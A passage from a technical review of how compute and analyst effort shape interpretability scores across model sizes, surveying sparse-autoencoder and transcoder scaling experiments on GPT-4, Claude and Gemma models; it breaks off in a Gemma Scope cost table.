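# How analyst effort and computing cost affect claims about interpretability across model sizes

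## What interpretability scores measure and what they cost to obtain

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the computations inside a trained neural network, most often a language model, to describe how it turns an input into an output. They usually summarize the result as a score, such as the share of the model's internal units for which they found a readable description, or the share of prompts on which they could explain the answer. People use scores from models of very different sizes to argue that large models are harder to understand than small ones, or that they are easier. But a score also depends on how much computing power and working time researchers used to obtain it, and they seldom use the same amount on a small model and a large one.

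### Features and dictionaries

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers, which move information between token positions, with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

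Interpreting the activations neuron by neuron mostly fails because a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and only a few concepts occur at once.

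Researchers therefore look for features. Barez and colleagues use "feature" to mean a geometric structure in the space of activations, in practice usually a direction, whose activity predicts that a concept is present and also causally affects the concept's expression. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The researchers found a group of features that represented Texas. When they suppressed these and switched on California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

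Researchers do not know a model's features in advance, so they learn them from data. The result is a dictionary, a large set of features with which they can rewrite any list of activations x as a sum with few terms:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength on the current token, which is zero for nearly all features. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network. Its encoder computes the strengths from x, and its decoder adds up the directions, weighted by those strengths, to rebuild x. Training penalizes both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many features at once. The two corresponding measures are reconstruction error, the share of the activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and L0, the average number of features active on one token. Either is easy to lower by letting the other rise. A much larger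 dictionary can lower both, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that this takes a lot of computing and that in the limit it assigns one feature to every data point, which explains nothing.

An SAE represents what is present in a layer, while a transcoder approximates what the layer does by predicting an MLP's output from its input. The most relevant version here is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses to study whole models. Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. Each feature therefore needs separate output weights for each of these layers, so a CLT for a model with L layers has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as ordinary transcoders with the same number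 of features.

Researchers can use a CLT to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. They substitute the CLT for the model's MLPs, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add "error nodes" for whatever the CLT failed to reproduce. The substitute then matches the original model's output on that prompt exactly, and the influence of each feature on the next can be computed as a simple product. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, active features, errors and candidate outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains and often still leaves hundreds of nodes for a person to read.

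### The stages of a project

A project of this kind has five stages, and they draw on different resources.

| Stage | Compute | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Running the model over a large body of text | Little, once the software exists |
| Train a dictionary | The training run, often repeated at several sizes | Choosing the size and the sparsity penalty |
| Label features | Running an explainer model, if one writes the labels | Reading examples of text on which each feature is active |
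| Trace a graph | A backward pass through the model for each feature traced | Choosing prompts, grouping features, following paths |
| Test by intervention | Rerunning the model with features suppressed or added | Designing the tests and judging the results |

The first two stages use mostly compute, and the last three use both compute and analyst effort. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from feature descriptions written by a language model, called an explainer model, but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to automate the grouping of related features but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed, so they grouped features by hand, which they call labor-intensive.

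A laboratory trains a dictionary once and can use it on any number of prompts, but it must repeat tracing and testing for each prompt. The effort and computation per explained behaviour therefore depend on how many behaviours share the dictionary. Computation also depends on the method. For an attribution graph, it is proportional to the number of features active on the prompt. Many other methods of finding circuits (the parts of a network that jointly produce a behaviour) test candidate connections one at a time, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the reason they need more computation as the number of components grows. Some newer methods learn which connections to keep, but they need one adjustable number per candidate connection, and the number of candidates grows with the square of the dictionary size.

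### The score as a function of model and effort

Let S(M, E) be the score that researchers obtain on a model M after spending effort E. Effort has at least two parts. Interpretation compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to collect activations, train dictionaries, trace graphs and run explainer models. Analyst hours are the time people spend choosing prompts, labelling and grouping features, and testing hypotheses.

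Suppose that one group reports S(M₁, E₁) for a large model and S(M₂, E₂) for a small one. The difference between the two scores splits into two parts:

S(M₁, E₁) − S(M₂, E₂) = [S(M₁, E₁) − S(M₂, E₁)] + [S(M₂, E₁) − S(M₂, E₂)]

The left bracket compares the two models at equal effort. The right bracket compares the small model with itself at two levels of effort. Published results give only the total because nobody measured S(M₂, E₁), the small model's score under the large model's budget. In an invented example, the large model scores 60% after 1,000 hours of computing and the small model scores 50% after 100 hours. If the small model would have reached 65% with 1,000 hours, the large model is harder to interpret even though its published score is higher.

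To account for effort, researchers need an effort curve, which plots one model's score against the resources spent on obtaining it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) measures something close to this for two small transformers trained with most of their weights forced to zero ("sparse") and two ordinary ("dense") ones. For each sampled weight, an explainer model proposed N short Python functions describing the contexts in which the weight matters. The researchers tested each function by switching the weight off everywhere except where the function applied, and kept the best one. As N rose from 1 to 150, the share of weights that passed the test increased, levelling off at about N = 100 on the sparse models and staying low throughout on the dense ones. Changing the explainer model shifted the shares by up to about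 30 percentage points, with stronger explainers giving higher shares. The four models ranked in the same order at every N and with every explainer, so in this case the ranking is much more trustworthy than the percentages.

Effort spent searching for explanations raises an interpretability score, while effort spent checking them lowers it, and a single total for E does not distinguish the two. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored descriptions on the same text that had produced them, 21.4% of sampled weights passed in one sparse model and 13.2% in a dense model of the same architecture. When they rescored the descriptions on ten fresh samples of text and kept only reliable passes, the figures fell to 9.6% and 1.5%.

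The curve also depends on which score one plots. With larger CLTs and longer training, Ameisen and colleagues obtained lower reconstruction error and better automated ratings of individual features. But when they perturbed features, the effects in the CLT-based substitute tended to match those in the real model slightly less well as the dictionary grew. Individual features also became more specialized. None of the features they examined was active on all twelve prompts in a set that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during".

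Even when the ranking of methods stays the same, the gap between them can depend on the budget. *Pando* (2026) compared interpretability methods on tasks built around decision trees. When the model gave no explanation of its decisions or a misleading one, and only three examples were available, a gradient-based method scored about 10 percentage points higher than a baseline that used only the examples. With more examples, every method improved and the gaps narrowed.

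Even when analysts spend equal effort on each model, comparing scores can mislead if the baseline differs between models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, re-examined an earlier study in which people looked at images that strongly activated a unit of a vision model and then picked which of two new images would also do so. In the earlier study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues replaced the example images with nearly uninformative ones, which should have lowered scores to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32. Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32 scored higher than ResNet-50.

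### How effort comes to differ

Laboratories often build bigger tools for bigger models. The largest cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Analysts, however, seem to give more attention to small models. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much research uses small models and simplified tasks, and that most methods need direct access to a model's weights, which outsiders do not have for proprietary systems. A large model may therefore have been studied with more compute but by fewer analysts than a small one, and it is not obvious which model the net bias favors.

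Analysts also decide when to stop working on a case. If they continue until they find an explanation, a hard case gets the same score as an easy one, and the extra difficulty is visible only in the hours spent. If they stop early, the hard case scores low partly because it received less work. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, for which the attribution graph didn't show the interesting step, how the model recognized the right answer. They investigated further by hand, found three features that were active on correct answers, and formed a partial hypothesis. On a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace the source of the model's refusal. A count of explained prompts would depend on how far they pursued such cases, and few papers record that.

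The choice of which results to publish also affects how interpretable a model appears. Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about this choice. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and call their published cases "a biased sample". At that rate, ten case studies require roughly forty attempts. If the same method worked only one time in ten on another model, a hundred attempts could produce ten equally good case studies, and a reader who saw only the case studies could not tell which model was easier to interpret.

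### Why the answer matters

Developers want to check what a trained system is doing internally as well as what it outputs. Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model optimizes for. If larger models need disproportionately more effort, such checks will fall behind as models grow, unless budgets grow even faster. Effort matters most when a check finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find problems with their present methods would be only modest evidence of safety, since they could easily have missed the relevant computation. Barez and colleagues recommend that every report state what fraction of the behaviours, features or computations it examined. That would help, but readers still couldn't tell from this fraction how much effort and computing the same coverage would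 take on a larger model.

Published claims about how model size affects interpretability conflict. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it, and see a risk that it widens with scale. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives reasons to expect this, though they are mostly expectations rather than measurements: larger models have more interacting components, they may have more severe superposition, and manual analysis of their individual attention heads becomes infeasible.

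By contrast, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained small adapters that let Qwen-2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters describe their own activations in words. The descriptions improved with model size, and they improved faster than the models' ability to describe the same topics when asked directly. Without a trained adapter, the method recovered less than 2% of topics at every size, so larger models had an advantage only after the effort of training adapters. The adapters also have more parameters in wider models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) found that four interpretability metrics improved with training compute in models designed to be interpretable from the start. Because the same training run produces both the model and its interpretability, the result is little evidence of how much effort or computing it takes to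 interpret an ordinary model after training.

Sharkey and colleagues expect dictionaries to be relatively expensive to train, because a dictionary typically has more parameters at a given layer than the model itself has there. They say that costs rise as models grow, but that "it remains unclear whether relative scaling costs are sub- or supra-linear". They explain in a footnote that this was unclear because, as of January 2025, no one had publicly tried to apply dictionary methods to every part of a model where they could be used.

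One way to make the question exact is to fix a target score and assume that the interpretation compute needed to reach it grows as the subject model's pretraining compute raised to the power β. If β is 1, interpretation compute remains a constant fraction of pretraining compute. If β is 0.8, a model with 100 times the pretraining compute needs about 40 times the interpretation compute, so the fraction falls by more than half. If β is 1.2, it needs about 250 times as much, and the fraction rises to about 2.5 times its previous value. The exponent means little without a fixed target, because a laboratory can always limit the compute used to interpret a large model by accepting a worse dictionary.

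## Scaling experiments: how dictionary training grows with the model

Researchers have to fix a target and vary the budget and the subject model separately to measure how the resources needed for interpretation grow with model size. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the first large experiments of this kind in 2024, both with SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-2 small, GPT-4 and a series of smaller models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Most later work on the resources dictionaries require extends or disputes the curves from these two papers.

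### Error and compute on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues used TopK SAEs. For each token, the encoder computes a strength for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so L0 always equals k. Researchers can then enlarge the dictionary without changing its sparsity, which is hard when sparsity is controlled by a penalty. Each dictionary covered a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the GPT-4-type models and three-quarters through GPT-2 small. The largest dictionary had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

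They measured normalized error, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a dictionary that does no better than always guessing the average activation. In one set of runs, they looked for the lowest error at each training budget, whether or not the dictionary had finished improving. Apart from the smallest dictionaries, the Gao and colleagues results on GPT-4 followed the curve

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

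Here C is the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute (the operations OpenAI spent on training GPT-4 itself). The constant 0.09 is a floor that the error approaches but never reaches. With so small an exponent, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 3,800 times as much compute. Solving the formula for C gives a price for each target:

| Target error | Compute, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute | Increase over the row above |
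|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| 0.25 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 25 times |
| 0.20 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 87 times |
| 0.15 | 0.44 | 1,400 times |

The labels on the published plot stop at a compute of 10⁻⁵ and an error of 0.2, so the third row is at the edge of the data or beyond it, and the fourth is an extrapolation. The fourth is also very sensitive to the floor, which is rounded to 0.09. A floor of 0.086 would lower the estimate from 44% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to 20%, and a floor of 0.094 would raise it to 100%. The estimate is useful mainly for showing how steeply the required compute rises, and it covers only one layer.

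### Training to convergence

Gao and colleagues call this way of measuring "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People want a lower loss from a language model because they train it for its predictions, but they train an SAE for its features. A larger dictionary gets a lower error partly because choosing k features from a longer list conveys more information about the activation. They therefore also trained dictionaries to convergence, meaning until the error stopped falling noticeably. The number of tokens this took grew with the number of features, n, as about n^0.65 on GPT-4 and about n^0.6 on GPT-2 small.

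The growth in compute follows from this. For every token, the encoder has to compare the activation with all n feature directions, so the cost per token is proportional to n. Most other steps can skip the inactive features, and Gao and colleagues report that the encoder's pass makes up much of the compute. Multiplying the cost per token by the number of tokens gives

compute to convergence ∝ n · n^0.65 = n^1.65

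Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about 3.1 times as much compute. Going from 131,000 features to 16 million, a factor of 128, takes about 3,000 times as much. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to do this for their largest dictionary, so they stopped its training early and left it out of the convergence series. They also point out that the token trend must break eventually, because the number of tokens per feature would otherwise shrink towards zero. If tokens had to grow in proportion to n, compute would grow as n².

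For dictionaries trained to convergence on GPT-4, they fitted the error as a joint function of n and k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term is the error floor. At k = 32, the formula reduces to about 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20. At k = 128, it is about 2.14 · n^(−0.221) + 0.18, so the error falls faster with dictionary size when more features may be active. The formula predicts that reaching an error of 0.30 takes roughly 16 million features at k = 32, compared with about 400,000 at k = 128.

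The joint law and the compute law give conflicting predictions for very accurate dictionaries. Even at k = 512, the largest value in the experiment, the joint law has an error floor of 0.157, so no dictionary of any size could reach an error of 0.15. The compute law predicts that reaching 0.15 would take 44% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Training to convergence should not make a dictionary worse, so the two fits cannot both hold that far from the data. Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor, because a large enough dictionary can reproduce any input. They added one because it made the fits much better, and they suspect that some of the activity has little structure to learn. In a test on pure random noise, error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 on GPT-2 small.

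### Larger subject models

Gao and colleagues report their most direct test of model size in two sentences and one plot. They trained dictionaries with k = 32 on models whose pretraining compute ranged from a millionth of GPT-4's to the full amount. Larger models needed more features to reach the same error. They also had worse exponents, meaning that each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller share of the error.

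If error falls more slowly with dictionary size on a larger model, the compute gap between models depends on the target error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error above the floor falls as n^(−0.20) on a small model and as n^(−0.15) on a large one, where n is the number of features. Halving that error takes 32 times as many features on the small model and about 100 times as many on the large one. If compute grows as n^1.65 on both, it increases about 300-fold on the small model and 2,000-fold on the large one. The exponent β that relates interpretation compute to pretraining compute therefore rises as the target gets stricter.

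Fixing k may also put large models at a disadvantage. Reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the width of the residual stream, which is narrower in a small model, so a limit of 32 active features is less restrictive there than on GPT-4. A larger model may also represent more concepts at once. According to the joint law, raising k from 32 to 128 cuts the dictionary size needed for an error of 0.30 on GPT-4 about 38-fold, and the compute to convergence about 400-fold. Nobody knows which k would make the comparison between models fair. At k = 128, the analyst also has four times as many active features per token to deal with, so a larger k moves some of the work from the computer to the analyst.

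Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found a similar effect of size in open models. They trained TopK dictionaries with 32,000 features on middle layers of three Qwen3 models, using 1.28 billion tokens for each. The best dictionary for the 1.7-billion-parameter model explained 79.6% of the variance in its activations, and the best for the 8-billion-parameter model explained 74.3%. The unexplained share was therefore about a quarter larger in the larger model.

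These were single training runs, and the results also depend on the choice of layer. Using a slightly different type of SAE on Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues explained 71.3% of the variance at layer 5, 68.1% at layer 15 and 69.7% at layer 25. This spread of 3.2 percentage points is more than half the difference between the Qwen models.

### Differences between layers

The 2024 curves each cover only one layer per model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the curves change from layer to layer. The study used 844 dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a suite that covers every layer of Google's 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. For each of the 68 layers, the researchers fitted an exponent that describes how quickly error falls as the dictionary widens.

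The exponent is high at the input, drops in the middle layers, and rises to a second peak about five-sixths of the way through the model. There it is within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' joint law gives for GPT-4 at k = 50. The agreement is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues probably chose a layer where extra features help more than usual. Multiplying their compute by the number of layers will therefore tend to underestimate the compute needed to cover a whole model to the same accuracy.

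Zaher and colleagues attribute the variation to the geometry of the activations. A dictionary approximates activations with sums of straight directions, which works less well if the activations lie on a strongly curved surface. In the 9-billion-parameter model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. Curvature changes with depth, so depth could have explained this relationship. The researchers tested this by leaving out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicting their exponents. Predictions based on geometry were more accurate than those from every formula based on depth alone.

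In real models, curvature also rises and falls with intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which activations vary locally. To separate their effects, the researchers built 150 artificial surfaces and trained dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 features on each. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionaries grew, while curvature mainly determined the error remaining at the largest size. On exactly flat surfaces, the dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly. If this carries over to language models, a laboratory could use a sample of activations to estimate, before training any dictionaries, which layers will need a lot of computing.

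Google trained the wider Gemma dictionaries for different lengths of time than the narrower ones, so the exponents mix the effect of width with that of training time. Most layers also have dictionaries of only two widths, which is too few to tell a slow decline from an approach to a floor. Because the widths differ between the two models, the study does not establish whether the larger model is harder to reconstruct with equal compute.

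### What the remaining error means for the model

An error of 0.2 or 0.3 is hard to judge by itself, so Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at the chosen layer with the 16-million-feature dictionary's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as they would expect from a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute.

By the more common measure, the same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the performance. That measure compares the damage done by the dictionary with the damage done by setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing a layer of the residual stream severely damages the model, so almost any dictionary scores well by comparison. The 10% figure is better suited to comparing models of different sizes because its baseline is more demanding and has the same meaning at any size.

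The 10% figure compares pretraining compute, not how much of GPT-4 the researchers understood. Prediction loss falls slowly as pretraining compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in equivalent compute. The figure does suggest that the activity missing from the dictionary matters more than its share of the variance implies, since it includes much of what separates GPT-4 from a model trained with a tenth of the compute. An analyst studying abilities found only in the largest models could find that a dictionary with a fairly low error has left them out. The figure also reflects replacing only a single layer. To follow a computation from input to output, researchers need dictionaries at many layers, and the errors can add up.

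Even when two models have equal reconstruction error, substituting SAE reconstructions may also degrade their performance by very different amounts. Zaher and colleagues cite earlier work in which this substitution raised a model's loss several times as much as a random disturbance of the same size, and the ratio varied by layer.

### Rare concepts and the size of a full dictionary

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To choose the size and training length, they first ran many smaller experiments. Compute is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, and for each amount of compute they looked for the combination that gave the lowest training loss. This lowest loss fell roughly as a power of compute. The best number of features grew somewhat faster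 than the best number of steps. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that tokens to convergence grow more slowly than dictionary size. Anthropic did not publish Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots, so outsiders cannot use these curves to relate training compute to model size.

Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left around 12 million live features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues changed how training starts and added a loss term that revives dead features, and only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary were dead. That left them with about 15 million live features from a dictionary half the size. Much of any difference in training compute between the GPT-4 and Claude 3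 Sonnet dictionaries would thus come from the training method.

Templeton and colleagues also examined which concepts have their own feature. They gave Sonnet a short prompt naming a concept, took the five most active features, had Sonnet describe them, and asked a person to judge whether a description was specific to the concept. Sonnet can list every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary.

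Whether a concept had a feature depended mostly on how often it appears in text. The researchers tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, 83 times as many as in the largest Sonnet dictionary. Training such a dictionary would take about 1,500 times as much compute if compute grows as n^1.65, where n is the number of features, and about 7,000 times as much if it grows as n². Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each feature, the data must grow in proportion to the number of features, which favours the higher estimate.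 Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiment.

The rule could explain why larger models need larger dictionaries. A larger model can learn about rarer things, and a dictionary has to grow in proportion to the rarity of the concepts it is meant to represent separately. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it used only one subject model. A dictionary that lacks a feature for a concept may also still represent that concept through other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State.

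Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expect that finding a full set for every layer would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, and conclude that this "won't be tenable" without more efficient algorithms. This is a judgement, since they had no estimate of how many features exist. It is compatible with the tiny fractions in the GPT-4 table because the targets are different. Training a dictionary for one layer of GPT-4 to an error of 0.25 takes a few millionths of pretraining compute, while training one with a separate feature for everything a model has learned could take more compute than training the model. Sharkey and colleagues left open whether the compute needed for dictionaries grows faster or slower than the compute needed for models, and the answer may well differ between these two targets.

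### Fresh and repeated activations

The 2024 experiments counted tokens without distinguishing new data from repeated data. Koriagin and colleagues separated the two by fixing the total number of activations processed during training and varying how many were unique, from all of them down to 1 in 128. The main experiment consisted of 96 training runs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with four dictionary sizes and three budgets.

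Repeating activations did not make up for having too few unique ones. A dictionary of 16,000 features trained on 128 million activations, including repeats, explained 58.0% of the variance when only 1 million were unique and 63.9% when all of them were. Repetition can improve the fit for features that occur in the stored data, but it cannot add features that never occur there. With enough unique data, however, repeats were almost as good as fresh activations. In the largest training runs, which used 1.28 billion activations, the 16,000-feature dictionary needed 20 million unique activations to come within half a percentage point of its best result. That number doubled each time the dictionary size doubled, reaching 160 million for 128,000 features.

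With the smallest sufficient set of unique activations, storage needs fell 8- to 64-fold across all twelve combinations of dictionary size and budget. For the smallest dictionary at the largest budget, the activations took up 153 gibibytes instead of 9.5 tebibytes. The effect on compute is smaller. Total compute is approximately

U · G + N · S

where U is the number of unique activations, G the cost of producing one by running the subject model, N the total number processed, and S the cost of one training update per activation. Reusing data lowers U but leaves N unchanged. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times, but a rough count is possible, with two operations per parameter to run the model as far as layer 15 and six per parameter to train the SAE. By this count, reuse cuts the compute for the 16,000-feature dictionary by a factor of eight or nine, but for the 128,000-feature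 dictionary by less than two, because training the dictionary itself has become the larger expense.

Reuse therefore helps most when the subject model is large and the dictionary is small. G grows with the subject model, so generating fresh activations takes more compute per token on a large model, even if the dictionary is identical. Some of the extra compute that earlier projects used to interpret large models may have gone to generating new activations when they could have reused old ones. Reuse would save less for very large dictionaries. If the amount of unique data needed kept growing in proportion to dictionary size, 16 million features would need about 20 billion unique activations, half the number of tokens that Gao and colleagues used. This estimate extrapolates across a 128-fold increase in dictionary size and to a different model.

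The fits also differ in shape. On Llama, Koriagin and colleagues' formula has a floor of 0.24 unexplained variance and a width exponent of 0.49, while Gao and colleagues' joint law at the same k has a floor of 0.20 and an exponent of 0.163. A higher floor with a steeper slope can often fit the measured points about as well as a lower floor with a shallower slope, but the two fits then predict very different unexplained variance for a dictionary much larger than any in the data.

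### Curved features

Extra units in a dictionary may not each reveal something new about the model, although scaling laws are often read as if they did. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when extra units would fail to do so. They call these units latents and reserve "feature" for what the model itself represents. Some features may be manifolds, which are curved lines or surfaces in the space of activations. The days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle. An SAE can approximate a circle with a few latents, or cover it with dozens that each respond to a short arc. Since the finer covering can lower the training loss, training may assign more latents to a common curved feature while rarer features still have none.

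Their model treats training as dividing n latents among features. It assumes that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and that the loss on a feature with m latents falls as m^(−b). A large a means that features quickly become rare, and a small b means that the loss on a feature keeps falling for a long time as it gets more latents. If a is smaller than b, the number of features found grows in proportion to n. If b is smaller than a, it grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)), so a growing share of the latents goes to features that the dictionary already covers. In a simulation with a = 0.5 and a sufficiently small b, a single curved feature, the most common one, was enough to limit a dictionary of 100 million latents to covering only 3 million features.

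The training loss falls as a smooth power law in both cases, so a scaling curve alone isn't enough to tell which case applies. The difference would still affect how much compute it takes to find features. Michaud and colleagues measured b at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. They speculate that a is between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how fast language models improve with size. With these values, a dictionary 100 times larger would find about 37 to 92 times as many features. At the unfavourable end, the compute needed to find D features would grow roughly as D^2.1 instead of D^1.65.

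They also estimate *a* at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents are active in Gemma Scope dictionaries, which would make the problem worse. This estimate looks mistaken. The slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, relate frequency to rank, and their own formula sets that slope equal to −(1+*a*), so *a* would be negative.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste latents in this way, and their best evidence suggests that the problem is limited. When they let the strength of a curved feature vary, as it seems to in real models, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. Latents that cover the same small surface should also point in almost the same direction, but they found few such latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries. In some dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a near-duplicate, but in the one they examined closely, the duplicates were all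 dead.

Templeton and colleagues' results on rare concepts also count against a severe version of the problem. As the number of live features grew more than tenfold, the frequency a concept needed to gain its own feature fell roughly in proportion. If most new latents had gone to concepts the dictionary already covered, this threshold should have fallen more slowly. A mild slowdown is harder to exclude, since even the unfavourable estimate above would have shifted the threshold by less than a factor of two. In individual cases, they saw larger dictionaries both split existing features and add new concepts. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, while the larger dictionaries also had earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

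More recent work shows that SAEs do split up some curved concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examined how several kinds of SAE represent years and days of the week. Single features responded to short, overlapping stretches of the curve, and only the whole group reflected the curve's shape. The study does not establish how many of a dictionary's features go to such groups, but it suggests extra work for analysts, who have to find out which features belong together before they can interpret any of them correctly.

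### From reconstruction to understanding

These experiments can measure how much compute it takes to reconstruct activations to a given accuracy. Researchers can repeat the training runs at many sizes under fixed rules, so the results are some of the cleanest evidence available on interpretation compute. Templeton and colleagues use the training loss as a stand-in for interpretability because low-loss dictionaries tended to have readable features, but they say it is unclear whether the scaling laws capture what they care about.

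Gao and colleagues used several other measures to test how reconstruction error relates to feature quality in GPT-2 small. Larger dictionaries generally had features that matched known concepts better, were easier to describe with simple text patterns, and affected fewer output tokens when removed. Increasing k, the number of active features, made simple descriptions less accurate but improved the other two measures until k approached the width of the residual stream. Lowering reconstruction error by increasing k can therefore make features harder to describe.

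Koriagin and colleagues similarly found that adding unique data greatly improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated ratings of the features' interpretability, which were already high with the smallest amounts of data. Feature absorption got worse in two of the three dictionary sizes they tested. Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to respond in some cases because a more specific feature responds instead, so an analyst who trusts the general feature's label will miss those cases.

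Feature counts are hard to compare across model sizes because they depend on the dictionary's training settings. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used small artificial networks whose task limits the number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features levelled off if the sparsity penalty was adequate, but kept rising if it was weak, because the SAE went on splitting features into spurious parts. The paper therefore recommends comparing networks only under identical settings. Most published dictionaries for large and small models, however, differ in size, sparsity and training length all at once.

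Checking descriptions also gets harder as dictionaries grow. A description such as "the word stop" may cover every case where a feature is active and many where it is not. Gao and colleagues note that this error becomes more serious as features become more specific. To detect it, researchers must test the description on text where the feature should be inactive. An earlier method has GPT-4 predict from the description where the feature will be active, but this was so expensive that Gao and colleagues used a much cheaper method based on short word patterns. The training curves do not include the expense of checking descriptions.

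Gao and colleagues report informally that most features in the GPT-2 small dictionaries seemed interpretable, even on randomly chosen examples, while many of the GPT-4 features did not yet respond to a single clear concept. GPT-4 may be harder to understand, or its dictionaries may have been further from adequate, since the largest had not finished training and a larger model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same error at equal k. Gao and colleagues expect that better methods and more scale could solve the problem.

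None of these experiments recorded analyst hours, which could grow at a different rate from compute. The 16-million-feature dictionary covers one layer of one model, and a person who spent one minute on each feature would need more than 130 years of full-time work to read them all.

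## Cost records: what large dictionary projects spent on models of different sizes

Only a few groups have trained dictionaries for many layers of a model. Their cost records are rougher evidence than scaling curves, because nobody held the target accuracy fixed, but they show how much laboratories chose to spend on small and large models.

### Gemma Scope

For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on the Gemma 2 models, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. They used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. In the two smaller models, they covered the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer.

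| Model | Layers | Sites | Features per dictionary | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | All 26 | All three | 16,000 | 4 billion |
| 2B | All 26 | All three | 66,000 | 8 billion |
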